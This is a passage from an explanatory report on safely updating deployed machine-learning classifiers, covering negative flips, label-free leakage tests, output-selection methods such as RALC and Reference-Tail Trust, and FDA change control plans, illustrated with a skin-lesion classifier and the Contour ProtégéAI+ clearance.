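The updater has to choose between these columns before the test. The test that allows no failures needs fewer examples, but it rejects many good updates. An update with a true failure rate of 0.02%, one-fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of passing it with 2,995 examples, compared with about 75% for the version that allows one failure.

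A sample of 3,000 independent examples is hard to collect in medicine. The hospital department that used DERM got 353 usable tissue diagnoses in three months. At that rate, collecting 3,000 would take over two years, even if every lesion belonged in the protected set. Several photographs of one patient don't count as independent examples. The test result is also an average over the whole set, so ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% for melanomas takes about 3,000 melanomas.

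Testing several candidate updates and releasing one that passes raises the chance of releasing a bad update. With four candidates, the updater can keep that overall chance to 5% by testing each at 1.25%, which raises the number of test examples needed from 2,995 to 4,380. The updater also can't use the test examples to improve a failed update and then retest it on them as if they were new.

### Declaring in advance where an update may act

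Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a release test that doesn't need labels. Before training, the developer declares a change envelope, which is the region of inputs where the update is meant to change decisions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the region later. Regulators have begun to accept changes that a manufacturer declares in advance, and the test is meant to supply evidence that an update kept to such a declaration.

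The test runs the old and new models side by side on ordinary traffic and counts changed decisions outside the declared region. If $d(x)$ is a model's decision on input $x$ and $E$ is the region, the quantity to limit is the leakage:

$$\lambda(E) = P\bigl(d_{\text{old}}(x) \ne d_{\text{new}}(x) \;\big|\; x \notin E\bigr).$$

A limit on the share of all decisions that an update may change wouldn't work, because a useful update has to change some decisions. In one experiment, medical questions made up 18.4% of the traffic, and training on medical questions changed 22.1% of the decisions on them. These intended changes affected 4.1% of all decisions, so the update would have failed an overall limit of 2% even if it had changed nothing else.

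Usama and Qadir tested language models on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. A medical update to one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed 9.9% of its decisions outside medicine. An accuracy test would have passed the update because accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions had switched between right and wrong.

Ordinary updates of this kind could not pass even a 5% limit on leakage. They passed when the developer also used distillation, training the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on unlabelled questions in the format the system would receive in use. Leakage from the medical update fell to 1.4%, and 650 unlabelled questions were enough to establish that it was below 5%. Distillation also reduced the update's gain in accuracy on a larger set of medical questions, from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

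Operators often want to check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is good enough. With an ordinary statistical bound, this leads to far too many wrong approvals. Usama and Qadir simulated an operator who recalculated the bound after every five questions, with true leakage exactly at the limit of 2%. The operator wrongly approved 33% of the updates, when the bound was supposed to allow 5%. Tests designed for continuous checking avoid this problem and need only modestly more questions than the minimum. For an update with no leakage and a limit of 2%, one such test needed 172 questions, while any valid method would need at least about 149.

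A low average can still hide a group in which an update changes most of the answers. In another experiment, the models were trained on 400 false facts, with distillation to protect everything else. Leakage was 5.3% for Qwen and 7.3% for Llama, so both updates would have passed a 10% limit. But the updates changed 89–90% of the answers in one group of questions, which covered subjects related to the edited ones. These figures imply that the group made up at most about 6% of the Qwen traffic outside the declared region and 8% of the Llama traffic. Similarly, if melanomas were under 5% of a skin clinic's cases, an update could change every decision about melanoma and still pass a 5% leakage limit. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring and testing important groups separately.

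Rounding in the arithmetic also limits how small a leakage can be established. Running the same model again with its inputs grouped differently changed 0.71% of Qwen's decisions and 0.95% of Llama's, so a limit of 0.1% on all decisions cannot be met on such hardware. Among decisions where the leading answer was clearly ahead, only 0.04% and 0.01% changed, so a 0.1% limit could still be realistic for labels in the protected set. However, rounding could still push a score of 0.9001 below a threshold of 0.9.

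The test compares decisions and ignores confidence, but an operator can choose what counts as a decision. If the possible decisions are "act on mole", "act on melanoma" and so on, plus "refer to a doctor", then a drop in confidence from 0.936 to 0.831 on a mole counts as a change because it crosses the acceptance threshold. The test then covers the threshold and still needs no labels. It also works when the new model has more classes, because it only checks whether the two systems made the same decision.

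The region is hard to define when an update adds a new class. The developer can't declare it to be "all dermatofibromas", because nobody knows which unlabelled photographs show one. The developer could instead use a rule based on the image itself, such as "lesions whose features lie within a set distance of the average dermatofibroma". The test counts necessary changes as leakage if the region is too small, and reveals little about old classes if it is very large. Usama and Qadir did not test an update that adds a class.

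### Choosing between the old and new outputs

A release test accepts or rejects an update as a whole. An operator who keeps the old model can instead choose between the old and new models' outputs for each input, and so use part of an update that would fail the test.

Träuble and colleagues introduced this problem for large collections of stored, unlabelled examples, with the rule described earlier that weighs the labels' probabilities against the harm of a negative flip. To get the probabilities, they use a table for each model showing how often it predicts each class when a given class is true. Suppose the old model is right on 90% of lesions and the new one on 95%, with errors spread evenly over three classes that are equally common. If the old model predicts "mole" and the new one "melanoma", the relative probabilities are

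$$\text{mole: } 0.90 \times 0.025 = 0.0225, \qquad \text{melanoma: } 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475.$$

Melanoma is about twice as likely as the current label, so the label changes to melanoma if positive and negative flips matter equally, but stays the same if a negative flip matters ten times as much.

Multiplying the numbers assumes that, for a given true class, the two models make their mistakes independently. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation for models trained on similar data. The approximation is worse when the new model is an updated copy of the old one, and worse still after distillation. The two models then share many mistakes, so their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

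To save computing time, the method runs the new model only on the examples whose labels are most uncertain, up to a fixed limit. It stores one probability per class for each example, without keeping the old models or their earlier predictions. In experiments on three image collections, Träuble and colleagues report competitive accuracy with far fewer negative flips than the alternatives. But a new patient has no stored prediction, so the hospital would have to run both models.

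### RALC

*RALC* (Yin, 2026) applies the idea to image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. A developer had fine-tuned road-scene segmentation models for rain and darkness and wanted to limit new mistakes on normal daytime images. For each image, RALC takes the predicted classes for some pixels from the new model and the rest from the old one.

It first ranks the pixels on which the models disagree by how much the new model's confidence exceeds the old one's. This gives a series of nested sets, from all the disagreements down to none. For each set, RALC adds up the extra errors it would have caused on $n$ labelled normal images, after subtracting corrections within each image. Call this sum $S$. An image counts as zero if its errors don't increase, and a further adjustment ensures that $S$ never rises as the sets shrink. On a new image, RALC uses the largest set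 $A$ for which

$$S + |A| \le (n+1)\,\alpha,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of pixels in the set and $\alpha$ is the permitted average number of extra errors per image. The true number of extra errors on the new image is unknown, but each replaced label can add at most one, so $|A|$ is a safe substitute.

The expected number of extra errors per normal image is at most $\alpha$ if the models and rules are fixed before calibration and the normal images are exchangeable. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was about 9,694 pixels, or 1.05% of an image. With ten calibration images, the rule can replace at most 106,634 pixels, or 11.6% of the image, however strong the evidence is. A rule that accepts or rejects all the changes together must therefore reject any image with more disagreements than that.

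For one model, SegFormer-B2, the table shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions in bad weather or at night, using ten calibration images:

| Which output the system used | Overlap |
|---|---|
| old model | 32.55% |
| old or new model, chosen for each whole image | 33.78% |
| RALC | 36.97% |
| new model throughout | 41.44% |

With ten images, RALC captured about half of the available gain. The caution turned out to be unnecessary, since the new model's measured extra errors on normal images averaged only 3,120 pixels, well within the budget, but ten images were too few to establish this. With 250 images, both selective rules accepted the whole update.

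Even when the guarantee holds, results for individual images and classes can get much worse. On one normal image, RALC introduced 42,324 more errors than it corrected. Overlap for the class "rider", which appeared in only 16 of the normal test images, fell from 35.47% to 21.30%.

RALC has to store and run both models. It took between 2.32 and 3.73 times as long as the new model alone, and the selection step took about 70 to 90 milliseconds per image. The delay may matter in a car but would hardly matter when classifying a photograph of a lesion.

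### Reference-Tail Trust

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, limit how far the served probabilities can move from the old ones. They work mainly with graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers in a citation network, using information from their neighbours. The old network's weights stay frozen, and a learned update changes the values inside it as it runs. For every item and every class $k$, the result must satisfy

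$$p_k^{\text{served}} \ge e^{-H}\, p_k^{\text{old}},$$

where $H$ is a limit that the operator chooses. With $H = 0.039$, a prediction at 0.936 can't fall below 0.9.

A checker calculates how much the internal changes could affect the output in the worst case. If it can't prove that every item in a request meets the required minimum, the system uses the old model's output for the whole request. The guarantee needs no labels and holds even if the update is useless, as long as the worst-case calculations are correct. It doesn't guarantee any improvement, which the operator has to measure separately.

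On a citation network, the update raised the probability of the true class by about 0.65% on average (a gain of 0.0065 in log probability). With 95% confidence, negative flips affected at most 0.51% of items. Each request took 1.42 times as long as running the old model once.

Much simpler corrections can meet the same floor. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez show that the floor holds exactly when the served probabilities are a weighted average,

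$$p^{\text{served}} = e^{-H}\,p^{\text{old}} + (1-e^{-H})\,q,$$

where $q$ can be any set of probabilities over the same classes. An operator could therefore run both models and average their outputs with these weights. A learned correction of the outputs achieved a gain of 0.0056 at 1.25 times the old model's running time, so the more elaborate method improved on it only slightly.

### When the new model has more classes

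None of these three papers tests a model that gains a class. Träuble and colleagues assume a shared list of classes, which matters because their method multiplies stored probabilities by new evidence. If "dermatofibroma" wasn't on the list when the old model labelled a lesion, its stored probability is zero and stays zero whatever the new evidence. The hospital can repair this by running the old model on known dermatofibromas to see which labels it gives them, and then recalculating the probabilities.

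The result also depends on how common the new class is. Suppose the old model labels 90% of moles and 60% of dermatofibromas as moles, and the new model labels 2% of moles and 80% of dermatofibromas as dermatofibromas. When the old model predicts "mole" and the new one predicts "dermatofibroma", the probability of dermatofibroma is 96% if the two conditions are equally common, but only 35% if moles are 50 times as common. By default, the method treats all classes as equally common, which would be a bad choice for a rare disease.

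RALC's bound survives the addition of a class, because replacing one label still adds at most one error whatever the new label is. For a classifier that gives each image a single label, the rule would allow a set of changes only if

$$S + 1 \le (n+1)\,\alpha.$$

To limit extra errors to 0.1% of old-class cases, the hospital would need at least 999 labelled old-class images, with no extra errors on any of them. That is fewer than the 2,995 in the release test because this guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, not with 95% confidence. New-class cases can't break the limit because the old model always gets them wrong, so a replacement can't do worse.

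The hospital could also extend the rule to confidence by counting a loss whenever the old model would have acted correctly and the combined system doesn't, including when the combined system refers the case. A replaced output can still cause at most one loss, so the same calculation applies. But if the system keeps the old model's output for a lesion, it also keeps a confidence score that ignores the new class and may now be too high.

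The probability floor causes the most trouble. In Reference-Tail Trust the output layer is frozen, so the network has no output for a new class at all. Adding one wouldn't be enough, because the floors for the old classes leave little probability for anything else. The old model gives a new class a probability of zero, so the served probability can be at most

$$1 - e^{-H}.$$

With $H = 0.039$, this is about 3.8% on every image, including a textbook dermatofibroma. The system could act on the new class at a threshold of 0.9 only if $H$ were at least 2.3, which would let the mole's confidence fall from 0.936 to 0.094. No single value of $H$ can both keep that mole above the threshold and let the system act on a dermatofibroma, so $H$, like the earlier limit on new logits, would have to depend on how likely the new class is for each image.

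## What regulated products and their rules show

A manufacturer that sells a lesion classifier to hospitals can't decide alone whether an update is good enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such software before it goes on sale, and a later change normally needs another review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, in a submission for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

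FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects, though an August 2025 edition has since replaced it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan under the new edition still has three parts, and changes outside the plan still need a new submission. The guidance is advisory, but the law behind the plans is binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

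### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also include how often updates are expected and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares the updated device with both the original version and the most recent one. If the update fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it records the result and doesn't release the update.

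Comparing each update with both the previous version and the original is necessary because small losses add up. Suppose each update may lower melanoma sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the device finds, by up to two percentage points from the previous version. Five updates could each pass and still lower sensitivity from 95% to 85% in total. If the same limit also applied to the original version, the second of these updates would fail.

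The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with and without each change, then describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The table shows what the manufacturer of the lesion classifier might put in a plan to retrain it on its three existing classes. The figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
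| description of modifications | retrain once a year on new photographs of moles, melanomas and keratoses, to raise melanoma sensitivity from 90% to 93% |
| modification protocol | test on photographs from clinics that supplied no training data, and allow at most one point more false alarms than in the original or the last version |
| impact assessment | estimate how many more harmless moles the device will refer, and whether dermatologists can see those patients |

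A plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically. The FDA suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates may go. A safe weight region could be one such limit, although the guidance doesn't name any technical method.

The FDA leaves the choice of performance measures largely to the manufacturer. The examples in its guidance use sensitivity, specificity and false-alarm rates, and the guidance doesn't mention calibration. A manufacturer that calculates sensitivity from predicted labels could therefore follow its plan exactly and miss a case like the running example, where the mole keeps its label but now goes to a doctor. A protocol that counted referral as a separate decision would catch the change.

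The FDA mentions changes in individual results only near the end of the guidance, in a list of questions for manufacturers to consider. One question is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and plans to tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. Rerunning the data would show which decisions had changed, and comparing those decisions with confirmed diagnoses would show which changes were negative flips. But the FDA raises the question under communication with users and doesn't ask for a limit on such changes before release.

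### Whether a plan can cover a new disease

By law, a change made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA says the device should generally also stay within its indications for use, which describe the conditions and patients it is for. The agency finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device will remain safe after most changes to its indications. It allows exceptions, such as a change that names another piece of equipment the device can work with.

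The guidance describes a hypothetical skin-lesion device that helps primary-care providers with diagnosis. The device's plan covers new smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, as long as the device performs equally well with them. Supporting a thermal camera, which the plan doesn't include, would require a new submission, and so would a version for patients to use themselves.

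Even the permitted change could alter the share of cases that clear a fixed acceptance threshold. Shakir and colleagues found that far fewer cases did so on smartphone photographs, so a test of equal performance would need to measure that share as well as accuracy.

None of the skin-lesion scenarios adds a disease, but another of the FDA's hypothetical examples describes a similar change. A device checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan covers better detection of misplaced tubes and more types of X-ray machine. The manufacturer then trains the model to find pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) on the same images. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission because the plan didn't include that function.

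The same applies when retraining produces a new ability by accident. In another example, a manufacturer retrains a model that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this new ability under the existing plan, even though the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

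These examples show that a new disease outside the plan needs a new submission, but not whether the FDA would have authorised a plan that included it. The guidance lists three types of change that may be suitable for a plan: better performance on the same task, new sources or types of input, and certain changes in use, such as a version for a subgroup of the existing patients. Adding a new disease isn't on the list, but the FDA says the list is not complete.

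Whether adding dermatofibroma to the lesion classifier requires a new submission probably depends on how the manufacturer worded the indications. If the device is indicated for identifying moles, melanomas and benign keratoses, adding dermatofibroma changes the indications and will most likely require one. If it is indicated for helping doctors classify common skin lesions, the manufacturer has a better case that the indications already covered dermatofibroma. The manufacturer would still have to name the class in the plan, with a test and a pass mark, before making the change. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss such questions with its reviewers before they submit anything.

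Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system doesn't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment, if the provider decided on it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. An unplanned change that alters the system's intended purpose does count. As in the United States, whether adding a disease alters that purpose would depend heavily on how the purpose is worded.

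### A cleared product: Contour ProtégéAI+

On 27 March 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 of Contour ProtégéAI+ and its change control plan, and GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance on 4 June. The software, made by GE HealthCare's MIM Software, outlines organs on medical scans to help staff plan radiotherapy. It is a useful comparison because the plan allows the manufacturer to add new outputs, although the software isn't a classifier with an acceptance threshold and a person must review every outline.

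The plan authorises five kinds of change, two of which involve cone-beam CT, a scan that a radiotherapy machine can take while the patient is in position.

| Authorised change | Does the plan require a comparison with the last released model? |
|---|---|
| new models for CT or MR scans | no |
| new models for cone-beam CT from three Elekta machines | no |
| retraining on better data | yes |
| retraining on a network design that the FDA has already cleared | yes |
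| using existing CT models on the same cone-beam scans | yes |

The manufacturer can add organs because the indications cover structures in a variety of anatomical locations on CT and MR scans. The plan lists the specific models and outlines to be added. The intended use excludes detecting or outlining lesions, so it would not cover a model that detects tumours.

Adding an organ is also technically easier than adding a class to a lesion classifier. Version 2.0 introduced separate networks for individual structures or groups of neighbouring ones, so adding an organ with its own network doesn't change the existing networks. In the lesion classifier, dermatofibroma has to share a softmax with the old classes.

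### What the product has to pass

Each structure faces three tests. The first uses the Dice score, which measures how far the software's outline $A$ and an expert's outline $B$ overlap:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

A score of 1 means the areas match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. A new structure must score at least 0.5 if it is small, 0.65 if medium-sized and 0.8 if large. For an existing structure, the pass mark depends on the performance the company has already published. The second test requires the average distance between the two outlines to be below 3 mm. For both tests, the FDA's published summary mentions an allowance for error but doesn't state its size. In the third test, users rate the outlines from 1 to 5, and the average must be at least 3. A rating of 3 means the outline needs small corrections that take less time than drawing it from scratch.

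A retrained model must still pass the overlap and distance tests, and on each it must not do worse than the last released model by more than a set margin. The manufacturer also has to check subgroups such as age ranges and scanner types. For each model as a whole, it measures how much of the outline a person would have to redraw.

A structure needs to pass only two of the three tests. A retrained model's outline could therefore overlap less with the expert's than its predecessor's did, and the manufacturer could still release the model if the distances and user ratings passed. The tests for the March clearance followed the same rule. Users gave the outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, an average rating of 2.6, which is below the pass mark, but the structure qualified because it passed the other two tests.

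The overlap and distance tests use averages, which can improve while one patient's result gets much worse. Suppose the manufacturer tests a retrained model on 20 scans, and the Dice score rises by 0.04 on 19 of them but falls from 0.90 to 0.30 on the last. The average still rises by 0.008. The FDA's summary doesn't report how many individual outlines got worse. The plan, as summarised, sets no limit on that number and includes no calibration measure, though calibration matters less for this product because a person checks every outline regardless of the model's confidence.

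The public results also don't show whether the latest update improved on the previous version. Version 2.0 includes an updated model for the male pelvis, but the summary compares it with an older method that derives outlines from a library of example scans. The tests used 189 images from seven institutions, and all the images for the new brain model came from one institution.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. For the sigmoid colon, the summary gives an average Dice score of 0.58 for the new model and 0.89 for the older method, a difference of −0.31. But it gives a lower confidence limit of 0.26 for the improvement, and a lower limit can't be above the measured difference. The figures for the rectum, the seminal vesicles and the penile bulb have the same problem. The older method's averages may be in the wrong rows, in which case the company's conclusion could still be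 correct, but a reader can't verify it from the table.

Hospitals have some protection of their own. MIM Software will tell customers when an update is available and send release notes so that they can decide whether to install it. Before deciding, a hospital could run the old and new versions on its own recent scans.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA expects manufacturers to keep monitoring safety and performance as they make changes under a plan. Among other things, it asks how they will track harm from each update, how they will notice a decline in performance for a subgroup of patients, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. For a classifier with an acceptance threshold, the operator could also monitor the share of cases it accepts and the error rate among them. The operator can calculate the share immediately but needs confirmed diagnoses to calculate the error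 rate.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on monitoring them after release. According to the National Law Review (2026), the paper considers devices that keep adjusting to local data and users. It suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model a device is built on as well as their own. The paper isn't guidance and sets no requirements. The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October.

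The paper does not cover ordinary lesion classifiers, but one that takes its features from another company's network can have the same weakness. Average confidence would be a poor way to monitor such a classifier, as Sahoo and colleagues showed in their experiment with disturbed features.

### Evidence from updates in use

The rules specify what manufacturers have to plan, test and record, but they provide no evidence of how well updated devices work in hospitals. All the device examples in the FDA's guidance are hypothetical, and the results for Contour ProtégéAI+ come from tests before release. Neither source compares an updated product in clinical use with the version it replaced.

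A hospital could collect such evidence by rerunning old cases, as the FDA's question to manufacturers suggests. The department that used DERM assessed 1,230 lesions in three months. If a new version changed the decision on 2% of them, staff would have about 25 photographs to review, which is manageable. They could identify the changed decisions even without a diagnosis.

Deciding whether the changes were improvements would be much harder. If the department's 353 usable tissue diagnoses were spread evenly, only about seven of the 25 changed cases would have one. Suppose the new version were right on five of those seven and the old version on the other two. If both versions were equally likely to be right, the new one would still be right on five or more of the seven about 23% of the time by chance. To learn whether the update had helped, the hospital would have to combine several years of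 cases or share results with other hospitals. It would also have to leave out any photographs the manufacturer had used for training, because the new version would perform better on those than on photographs of new patients.
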